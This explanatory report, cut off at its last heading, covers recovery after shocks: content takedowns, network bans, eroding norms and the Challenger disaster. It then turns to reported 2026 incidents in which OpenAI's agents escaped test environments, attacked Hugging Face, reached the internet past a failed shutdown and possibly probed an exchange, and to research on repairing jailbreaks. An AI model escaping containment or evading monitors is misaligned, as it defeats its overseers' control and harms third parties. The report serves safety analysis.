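Estimates vary between models. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated a platform that hides everything on a topic at once. Hiding the topic within 30 minutes prevented 94 per cent of posts, and hiding it after four hours prevented 56 per cent. This stops every chain of posts at the same time, whereas in Schneider and Rizoiu's model each new post stays up until it reaches its own time limit.

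### Deadlines and actual removal times

Since June 2022, platforms in the EU have had to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. Authorities had issued only about 350 orders by the end of 2023, according to Pingen's *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (2024). heise online's *Combating terrorism* (2025) reports that Germany's federal police issued 482 in 2024, up from 249 the year before. That is little more than one order a day, whereas Facebook removed 17 copies of the Christchurch video every second.

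For illegal content in general, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" but sets no deadline in hours. Earlier laws in Germany and Austria allowed 24 hours for obviously illegal posts and seven days for others. The Act also requires platforms to file a record of each removal. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the records from 2024 to estimate how long illegal posts had been online. The averages were 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

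These averages cover different kinds of material. Copyright violations made up 92 per cent of YouTube's cases, and YouTube took an average of 276 days to remove them. The two platforms were about equally fast at removing hate speech, with an average of 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. TikTok took 8 days on average to remove terrorist content. The records leave out illegal posts that platforms never removed and most of the posts they removed under their own rules without judging whether they were legal.

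Most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours from notification to removal. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone notices the post. The exposure window starts when a post appears, but the legal deadline starts only when the platform receives a notice or an order. If one day of TikTok's six-day exposure window came after notification, cutting that day to an hour would shorten the window by only about 16 per cent, so finding posts sooner would help more.

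Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts. Removing posts after an average delay of under nine hours reduced the spread by at least 95 per cent. With an average delay of one day, people saw illegal posts about 60 per cent less often than without removal, and beyond 46 days removal made almost no difference. These results are probably too optimistic for re-uploaded videos, because removing a post in the simulation also deletes every reshare of it, while a platform that deletes one copy of a video still has to find the others.

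### Do banned networks come back?

When a platform bans a whole network of accounts, the ban is now the shock and the network is the system that has to recover. Suppose a network has 10,000 followers, each ban removes 90 per cent of them, and the remainder doubles every month. The network needs about 3.3 months to recover from a ban. If the platform bans it every two months, it falls to 1,000, grows to 4,000, falls to 400, grows to 1,600, and continues to shrink from one cycle to the next. If the bans come every four months, it recovers fully each time.

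Studies of real networks suggest that repeated bans can weaken them. J. M. Berger and Heather Perez reported in 2016 that Twitter's suspensions kept the English-speaking network of Islamic State supporters from growing. Users who came back after repeated suspensions had fewer followers and posted less, and they rarely regained their earlier reach, even when the suspensions eased. These findings don't give a fixed recovery time because many of the accounts did not recover while the researchers were watching.

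A single ban can also have a lasting effect. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that after Reddit banned two hate communities in 2015, more of their members than expected left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. *X under Musk's leadership* cites evidence that the followers of banned users on X posted less toxic material afterwards.

Banned groups may rebuild elsewhere, though. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two Reddit communities that had moved to their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but one of them, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. A platform that measures only its own posts would count the ban as a success. Shared databases also cover only the companies that take part, and X left GIFCT in 2025.

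### Does speed cause wrongful removals?

Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million new videos show a real attack, and a detector finds 95 of them but also flags one in 1,000 innocent videos. Reviewers would then receive about ten false alarms for every real attack. Rosen gave this as a reason Facebook could not simply make its live-video detection more sensitive, because thousands of streamed video games might keep reviewers from finding the one real attack.

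Reviewers also have little time for each case. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates that Facebook has 15,000 moderators, each handling 600 to 800 reports a day, and conclude that platforms have enough staff to meet EU rules. At that rate, a moderator working an eight-hour day has 36 to 48 seconds per report. This may be enough to recognise a known video, but it is hardly enough to decide whether an unfamiliar post breaks a particular country's law.

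Some evidence suggests that platforms remove a lot of legal speech. Truong and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and YouTube comments in Germany, France and Sweden, which found that 87.5 to 99.7 per cent of the comments that disappeared were legal. These percentages are not error rates, because legal comments can still break a platform's rules and some users delete their own. They also don't show that platforms removed legal comments because they were acting too quickly.

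The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that moderating terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. The European Commission has said there is no evidence that the one-hour rule has compromised individual rights, but the digital rights group EDRi (2024) objects that the Commission pays too little attention to wrongful removals.

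A low number of appeals would not prove that removals are accurate, because users can appeal effectively only if the complaint system works. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, examined large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and found that internal complaint systems often worked poorly and disputes took a long time. The shared database also gets little checking, as members had given feedback on only about 2 per cent of its hashes by the end of 2025, though most of that feedback agreed with the label.

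Truong and colleagues suggest removing only obvious cases immediately and showing doubtful posts to fewer people until someone has reviewed them. A match with known attack footage is usually an obvious case, but a hash identifies only the footage, not the reason for posting it. Facebook banned the Christchurch video even in news reports and in posts condemning the attack. That made fast removal easier, but it also meant removing some posts meant to inform people.

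## Do norms and oversight recover between violations?

A norm protects people only while enough of them follow it, and whether they do depends largely on what they expect of one another. Nobody can therefore repair a norm the way a platform can block a known video, by adding its fingerprint to a database.

### How expectations hold a norm together

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two expectations behind a social norm. People expect most others to follow it, and they expect others to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Someone who dislikes queuing for a bus will still queue if everyone else does and would object to a queue-jumper.

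A visible violation weakens people's expectation that others will comply with a norm. If nobody objects, it also weakens their expectation that others disapprove of violations. A sanction can restore the expectation of disapproval quickly, because everyone who sees it learns that people still disapprove. The expectation of compliance can recover over time, as long as people see enough compliance to outweigh the violations they remember.

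Suppose 100 people visit a park every day and ten of them always drop litter. The other 90 take theirs home unless they have seen more than 30 people a day littering, on average, over the past week. One day 25 tourists litter as well. The weekly average rises only from 10 to about 14, so the norm holds. If this happens on six days in one week, the average passes 31 and the 90 start littering too. If the six days are each a week apart, the 90 keep taking their litter home because the average never rises above about 14.

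The norm doesn't return when the tourists leave, because all 100 regular visitors now litter. To bring it back, someone would have to stop at least 70 of them from littering for a week. The park has a threshold, like the fish stock that died out below 20 kilotonnes, and its recovery time is one week because that is how long people remember.

### Experiments on decline

In 2008 Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg tested whether visible violations spread. They staged minor disorder in the Dutch city of Groningen and counted how many passers-by then broke a different rule.

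| Visible violation | What passers-by did | With order | With disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Dropped a flyer they found on their bicycle | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles chained to a fence despite a ban | Walked through a closed entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Dropped a flyer they found on their car | 30% | 58% |
| Sound of illegal fireworks | Dropped a flyer they found on their bicycle | 52% | 80% |
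| Graffiti on a letterbox | Took an envelope with a visible €5 note | 13% | 27% |

These large effects come from small samples in one city, with fewer than 80 people in each condition. In three similar experiments in Germany, published in 2015, Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring also found that disorder led to further violations, but only where little was at stake. A 2020 review of the wider research on disorder and crime, by Charles Lanfear and colleagues, found little consensus and few studies that could establish cause and effect.

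The Groningen experiments compared different people in tidy and untidy places, so they measured decline, not recovery. Keizer and colleagues came closer to measuring recovery in 2013, when they reported that people who saw someone restoring order became more likely to follow other norms. That effect was immediate, so it doesn't show how long a norm takes to recover or whether the improvement lasts.

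Violations may also influence people more than compliance does. Bicchieri, Eugen Dimant and colleagues (2022) had participants repeatedly choose whether to give money to a charity or take money from it, after seeing what others had done. Nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's choice, and nobody could punish anyone. When participants didn't know whether they had anything in common with those people, they copied violations and ignored compliance, so compliance fell quickly. When they knew they were socially close to the people they observed, they copied both, and the decline stopped.

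If people copy only violations, good behaviour does not repair the norm. This corresponds to a healing rate of zero in the flow-kick model, in which damage heals gradually between shocks. Longer intervals between violations would then delay the collapse but not prevent it. Even in the more favourable condition, the experiment showed only that a decline can stop, not that a damaged norm recovers.

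Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for the threshold directly. They put 194 people into ten online groups, in which pairs saw a photograph of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one and who made up about 15 to 35 per cent of the group. Minorities below roughly 25 per cent failed to change the convention, while larger ones got most of the group to adopt the new name.

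The 25 per cent threshold can vary. In the researchers' simulations, the required minority was larger when people remembered more of their past interactions. People may also defend a norm longer if they believe in it, whereas they have little reason to care what a stranger's face is called. The experiment didn't test whether the old name would return after the newcomers left.

### What sanctions can restore

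Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter measured recovery more directly in an experiment published in 2000. Students in groups of four received 20 tokens each round and could put any number of them into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor ended up 0.6 tokens worse off. In groups whose membership changed every round, students contributed 19 per cent of their tokens on average. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, they contributed 58 per cent.

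When students began without punishment, contributions declined for ten rounds, then jumped as soon as punishment became possible. In groups that began with punishment, contributions fell once it was removed. Sanctions can therefore restore cooperation almost immediately, but that cooperation may last only as long as people expect the sanctions to continue.

A badly chosen sanction can weaken a norm even after the sanction is removed. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten Israeli day-care centres for 20 weeks, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but parents were still arriving late just as often four weeks later. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made the extra time something they could buy.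 The norm had not recovered when the study ended, though four weeks is too short to prove that it was gone for good.

### When the standard itself moves

Inspectors and safety boards also depend on norms, including a shared sense of which warnings are serious enough to stop work. In her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how that sense can change, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

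The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber rings sealed each joint. The designers expected hot gas would never damage the rings. On the second flight, in 1981, the gas wore away about 1.3 millimetres of one. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal after losing nearly twice as much, so engineers accepted some erosion as long as it stayed within that margin and the joint had the second ring as a backup.

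In January 1985, after a launch at 12°C, engineers found that gas had blown past the first of the paired rings sealing the space shuttle's booster joints. That April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the one behind it. NASA made the problem a formal reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for each later flight. On 27 January 1986, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching in weather colder than they had experienced. NASA officials objected, and the manufacturer's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle Challenger broke apart the next day, 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

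Vaughan found the same sequence again and again. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials declared the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules, but each safe return became evidence for accepting the next anomaly. She rejects the explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

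Safe returns were weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would succeed 38 per cent of the time. The shifting standard was a separate problem. Suppose a safety board investigates only damage that is at least 20 per cent worse than the worst it has accepted. If each incident is 15 per cent worse than the last, damage doubles over the next five incidents without an investigation. A board that kept comparing damage with the first incident it accepted would have investigated two incidents later, when damage was 32 per cent worse.

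The official standard for deciding whether shuttles flew had shifted, but not everyone's judgement had shifted with it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer, warned in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause deaths.

After the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint that had failed, and it never lost another shuttle to that fault. In 2003, however, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. The investigation board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster, so oversight had apparently not recovered in 17 years.

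### OpenAI's incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Another OpenAI model escaped two months later.

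| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers the attack and moves to stop it |
| Late July | A two-week pause in some training begins |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause and new controls |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and a second pause begins |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its revised controls |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued and the largest planned one stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff were now expected to pause an activity if it triggered a top-priority alert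 and they could not determine within 30 minutes whether it was a false alarm.

OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. She added that outsiders could hardly judge whether the new controls were adequate, because the company had not yet published a full technical report on the attack.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes in September, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. That is about two hours longer than the August rule was meant to allow. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The company's statement in IANS's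 *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) suggests that only the second assumption held.

The second pause was shorter but broader, covering all training and evaluation of the most capable models and any other use of them with tools. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

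EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the controls in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Models now train without live internet access, and the system automatically pauses any that reach it. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. Models must pass a safety review before employees use them and another before public release. OpenAI doesn't claim that its test environments are impossible to breach.

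### What the dates can show

The second escape came 62 days after OpenAI stopped the first and 33 days after it announced the new controls. On 9 September, 11 days before the second escape, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company had strengthened its monitoring and isolation. Kahn concludes that the August controls were insufficient, which is hard to dispute in the case of isolation.

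Detection had improved, though. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November. In September, OpenAI's own monitors raised the alarm within minutes. The safeguard's parts had recovered to different degrees, so no single date marks its recovery. The new 35-second limit speeds up only the last step, from the order to the halt, so the model still runs for as long as staff take to give the order.

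The dates don't show whether the September weakness already existed in July. The first repair may have missed it, or someone may have introduced it while rebuilding the system. Either way, the holes that the July agents used could have been closed for weeks by September, as in the open-hole model, where closing one hole leaves the others open. The repair was also unfinished in August, when OpenAI wrote that it had "started implementing" its stronger requirements and that many tasks were still on hold.

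The models had also changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the company's new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Restoring July's level of protection would not have been enough for such a model, even if that level had been adequate for earlier ones.

A quiet period after the second pause would not yet be strong evidence of recovery. If escapes came at random, once every 62 days on average, there would be a 46 per cent chance of none in the 48 days from 1 October to 18 November. There may also have been more than one incident in September. Kahn reports that the research group Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

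### Did OpenAI's standard drift?

In a lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own policies and, in the weeks before the July attack, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The state also says the company admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

OpenAI's account fits better with staff missing earlier escapes than with staff ignoring them. The company says that before August it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training that used tools. That would be a failure of monitoring, whereas seeing the escapes and carrying on because nothing terrible had happened would resemble the Challenger decisions.

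OpenAI's official standard became stricter after July, the opposite of what happened at NASA before 1986. The second pause covered more than the first, although the September incident was much smaller than the July attack. OpenAI also says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself time to meet its safety standards (EconoTimes). But it expects to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Pauses could become so routine that nobody asks why they keep being needed.

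Other changes had loosened the standards before the attack. OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of control, but weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that makes its limits depend on its rivals is complying conditionally, like the visitors to the park. If one company violates the norm, the others may then stop following it, though a public pause may also strengthen it.

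So far the public has mostly had to take OpenAI's word that its repairs work. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has said that a full investigation of an incident like July's could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. The second pause lasted 11 days. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October, according to Reuters. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began letting METR and three other groups assess its safeguards from inside in November.

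## How quickly can a language model's safeguards be repaired after a jailbreak?

Jailbreaks are easier to study than escapes like those at OpenAI, because researchers can copy a safeguard, break it and time the repair. Judging by published figures, developers can build and test a new classifier within hours. Noticing the jailbreak and releasing the fix can take days, and retraining the main model can take months. Developers can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

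### From the first jailbreak to the fix

To recover from a jailbreak, a developer has to notice it, reproduce it, build a fix, check that the fix doesn't block too many harmless requests, and release the fix. Two companies have published times for some of these stages. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make biological weapons. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers.

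| Stage | Anthropic | Sangfor |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the jailbreak | No figure | No figure |
| Reproducing it and collecting examples | No figure | 2 hours |
| Building the fix | 30–40 minutes | 14 hours, or 22 in harder cases |
| Testing it | 1–2 hours | Not listed separately |
| Releasing it | Sometimes days | No figure |

Sangfor's 14 hours consist of five for generating training examples, three for checking them and six for training.

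The stages without figures may well be the longest. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to fix a vulnerability in one to ten days. Building and testing take less than three hours of that, so halving their time would hardly speed up recovery. Ming and colleagues likewise report that Sangfor's pace now depends on how quickly threats are discovered and on the release review, not on engineering.

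Automation let Sangfor handle many more threats. Its staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each repair and could handle three or four new threats a month. Sangfor faced 15 in two months of 2026, so staff working by hand would have fallen behind by about four a month, as in the queue model. The automated process closed 14 of the 15, and staff took over the other after it failed twice.

### Noticing and reproducing a jailbreak

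Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists three ways of finding jailbreaks. Slower but more accurate classifiers check conversations after they take place, outside firms watch public forums and black markets, and a bug bounty pays people who report a jailbreak. Sangfor also relies on customer complaints, its own testers and new research papers. To find harmful topics that nobody has thought of, it looks for conversations unlike anything in its training data and alerts staff once 30 similar ones accumulate. This threshold spares staff many false alarms, but the first 30 conversations get through, and a rare, dangerous request might never reach that number.

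Bounties for jailbreaks have grown since 2025, when Anthropic's programme paid up to $26,000 for one that worked on most questions in a dangerous field. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A bounty shortens recovery only if the finder reports the jailbreak promptly instead of using or selling it.

In a public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average. Later tests, including a bounty, turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found a fix for each. New jailbreaks could appear more often than every 50 hours if many people searched at once. Fifty equally skilled people would find one an hour on average, although some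 would find the same vulnerability.

Once staff receive a report of a jailbreak, they need to know whether it works and how much harmful output it allows. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, automated part of this check by testing whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other questions known to be harmful. The tool missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks when set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. That false-alarm rate is too high for retraining a classifier automatically, but the tool could alert human analysts to new kinds of attack.

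Developers also have to decide which jailbreak to fix first. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Staff can raise the rating, and so the jailbreak's urgency, if they don't expect a fix soon.

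### Checking for wrongful refusals

A repair can make a safeguard worse for ordinary users. After Anthropic trained a classifier on new attacks, the classifier blocked 21.5 per cent of the harmless questions in one advanced biology set, up from 17.9 per cent. The company expects that adding more harmless biology to the training data would lower that share.

About half of the 4,000 examples Sangfor generates for each new threat are harmless, and many of these closely resemble the harmful ones, so the classifier can't do well by blocking everything in an unfamiliar style. For one kind of attack, the old classifier blocked 67 per cent of harmless requests written in the same style, while the repaired one blocked 1.7 per cent. The old classifier already caught 97 per cent of the harmful requests, so this repair helped ordinary users more than it hindered attackers.

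Before release, Sangfor gives each new version a score out of 100 that reflects both missed attacks and wrongful blocks. The version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. Because each version is compared only with the one before it, protection against an old threat could drop by five points with every repair. That didn't happen in the published record, where the score for the first repaired threat was 96.7 just after the repair and 96.2 five versions later.

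### Which part to repair

A developer can often choose between a quick fix around the model and a slower one inside it.

| What changes | Typical time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, filters or stored examples | No training needed, only testing and release | Reworded attacks may get through |
| Classifier | Hours to build, often 1–10 days in all | May block more harmless requests |
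| The main model's safety training | Often months behind the latest jailbreaks | Slow and expensive |
| A new model or a new design for the safeguards | Weeks to months for a new design, the next release for a new model | The old weakness stays open meanwhile |

Piet and colleagues say a main reason to use a separate classifier is that it can be updated quickly. It is usually much smaller than the main model, and a developer can replace it without changing how the model answers other questions. Sangfor trains each version of its classifier from the same starting point, so if one is bad, staff can go back to the last good one. According to Anthropic, its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

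Jailbreak detectors need regular updates. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of jailbreaks from 2023 and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over nine months. In a stricter test, which allowed only one wrongful block per thousand harmless prompts, weekly retraining cut the miss rate from 4 to 0.3 per cent. The detector labelled its own new training examples, which worked as well as having people label them all. Self-labelling worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, and the researchers warn that it fails against completely new kinds.

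A developer can also make an existing classifier stricter by changing its threshold for blocking requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models. When it launched the model's biology safeguards, Anthropic knowingly accepted that they would block many harmless requests, and it sent those requests to a less capable model. A wide margin can protect the model while staff train a more precise classifier, but more legitimate requests are blocked in the meantime.

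When developers repair a vulnerability before releasing a new model, customers are never exposed to it. Between May and August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again. The teams met about once a week.

### Learning from a single jailbreak

Anthropic's quick repairs build on a method that Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed in *Rapid Response* (2024). By then, attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of their release. The researchers asked how much a developer could learn from the first few successful attacks, rather than trying to build a safeguard that nobody can break.

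RapidResponseBench uses six known types of jailbreak against three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and smaller models from Meta and Mistral). A classifier screens the requests to each model. The benchmark gives the defence a few successful examples of each type of jailbreak, or only one in some tests. It then tests the defence on new attempts of the same types, with different harmful requests, and on modified versions that weren't in the examples. It also measures how often the system refuses harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations.

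One example is not enough to train a classifier, so a language model writes variations of it. The model summarizes how the jailbreak works and then applies the same approach to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each type of jailbreak. Some were unusable, including one in which a request for bomb-making instructions had turned into a request for a household warning device.

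They tried five ways of using the examples and variants.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Trains the classifier further on the attacks and on harmless requests | Best overall |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks | Strong against the same types, much weaker against modified ones |
| Embedding | Converts requests to numbers and sorts them with a simple statistical model | Also much weaker against modified attacks |
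| Guard Few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks before it judges a request | Lost less of its effect against modified attacks |
| Defense Prompt | Adds a reminder about safety to the user's request | Sometimes did better against modified attacks than against the same types |

Given one example of each type of attack, Guard Fine-tuning cut the success rate of attacks of the same types more than 240-fold, and that of modified versions more than 15-fold. Of every 1,000 attempts that would have succeeded before the repair, about four would still succeed if they were of the same types, and 64 if they were modified versions. An attacker who slightly changes the jailbreak therefore succeeds more often than one who repeats it, but still far less often than before the repair.

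The variants accounted for much of this. When Guard Fine-tuning used only the original examples, an average of 12 per cent of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with 1.3 per cent when it used 1,000 variants per type. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less consistently. For a developer with plenty of computing power, generating more variants is probably easier than waiting to observe more attacks, which would also leave the model vulnerable for longer.

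All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. Guard Fine-tuning had the smallest effect, partly because they adjusted the classifier after training to keep its refusal rate the same. They also took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection, so the test may understate how often the classifier refuses harmless requests on specialised subjects. The rise in wrongful blocks on Anthropic's biology questions also suggests this.

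### What the benchmark leaves out

The biggest gap in this evidence is that the attackers don't respond to the repair. The modified attacks simulate people adapting old jailbreaks, but nobody studied the new classifier to find a way past it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair process works might design jailbreaks to exploit it. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

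Anthropic ran a slightly more realistic test. It split about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its classifiers into earlier and later sets. Training on variants of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 to 0.53 per cent. The attackers had time to adapt, but only to the old classifier. The twentyfold improvement therefore shows how well the repair would have worked against attackers who didn't know about it.

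The benchmark also assumes that the developer can identify successful jailbreaks by analysing the model's answers afterwards. If a group uses a jailbreak privately for a month before anyone notices, a classifier that takes 40 minutes to build does not prevent that month of use. Attackers can also corrupt the repair process itself, as *Rapid Poison* showed in 2026.

Whether a fast repair prevents harm also depends on how long the attacker needs the model's help. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm, because the attacker still has the answer after the repair. Anthropic expects that someone without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If so, blocking a jailbreak after five days would interrupt most such projects. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker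 if a little help is enough.

In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective jailbreaks of this kind to be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. By the open-hole formula, if each jailbreak stayed available for five days, a new one could appear no more than about every seven weeks to keep the total to one day in ten, or every three weeks to keep it to one day in five. If repairs took ten days, the jailbreaks would have to be twice as far apart.

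### Looking up known attacks

Some newer defences avoid training altogether by keeping a database of attacks. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up known attacks similar to each incoming request, then uses them to work out what the user really wants and whether the request is a jailbreak. Staff respond to a new type of attack by adding examples to the database. They can also adjust how readily the system blocks requests, to trade some usefulness for more safety.

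*GuardrailAgent* (2026), published in November, goes further by filling its databases automatically. One check screens the user's request and another screens the model's answer. If the first misses a jailbreak that the second catches, the system saves the request as a candidate for the database. It also searches for new jailbreak research and published collections of jailbreaks. This can make the noticing stage very short, but only for attacks that either check catches or that someone has published.

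Ming and colleagues object that a database can't include an attack until somebody has encountered it, and that such systems often miss variants. They are defending a rival approach, but Peng's results partly support their objection. Guard Few-shot, which also looked up similar attacks, performed worse than the classifier trained on the same material. A developer could use both methods, adding the new attack to a database immediately and training a classifier over the following days.

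### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and this can weaken its safeguards even when the examples are harmless. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which the share of harmful requests a model answered rose from under 5 to over 40 per cent. Its remedy is to attach a small separate network that scores the safety of each request, leaving the fine-tuned model unchanged.

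Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired the model itself. They chose one example from 256 candidates, a question about getting around security checks paired with a polite refusal, and trained the damaged model on it ten times. This took a minute or two of computing time. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
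|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

When Zhang and colleagues repaired models fine-tuned for ordinary customer tasks, such as writing database queries, the models remained almost exactly as good at those tasks. They explain the quick recovery by showing that the change needed to restore safety is simple and almost the opposite of the change harmful training makes.

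All three models recovered, if recovery means returning to their earlier level of protection. But the Mistral model wasn't very safe to begin with, and after the repair it still answered about one in six harmful requests. The method restores safety training that fine-tuning has damaged, so the results don't show that one example could block a new jailbreak in a model whose safety training is intact.

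### Why developers can't recall open weights

All these repairs require control of the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that customers send their training data to a provider, which trains and runs the model on its own servers. The provider can repair the model, and every customer gets the repaired version.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and they are open if the developer lets anyone download them. Anyone who does can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor conversations, add a classifier or switch the model off. The developer can publish a safer version and delete the old one from its website, but existing copies keep working and people can share them, as they did with the Christchurch video.

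Developers of open models, like software companies, can't force everyone to install a patch. Software customers usually want the patch because it protects them, but someone who uses a model to cause harm has every reason to keep the unpatched version. They can also remove safeguards that came with the model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model for less than 20 cents, even though they did it through a service OpenAI controlled. Recovery time for a misused copy of an open model is therefore unlimited, however quickly the developer finds a fix.

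A responsible company that runs an open model for its customers can still protect them by adding its own classifier, updating it every week and retraining the model after fine-tuning. Closed models can also lose this protection if someone steals their weights and makes a version without safeguards widely available, because classifier updates would not reach the stolen copies. Anthropic's safeguards report considers this possibility, which the company thinks is unlikely because of its security measures.

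## What happened in 2026 when jailbreaks kept coming?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the US government learned of a jailbreak within three days. Customers then lost access to the model for almost three weeks. This is a rare case in which outsiders can date most of what happened after a jailbreak.

### From launch to suspension

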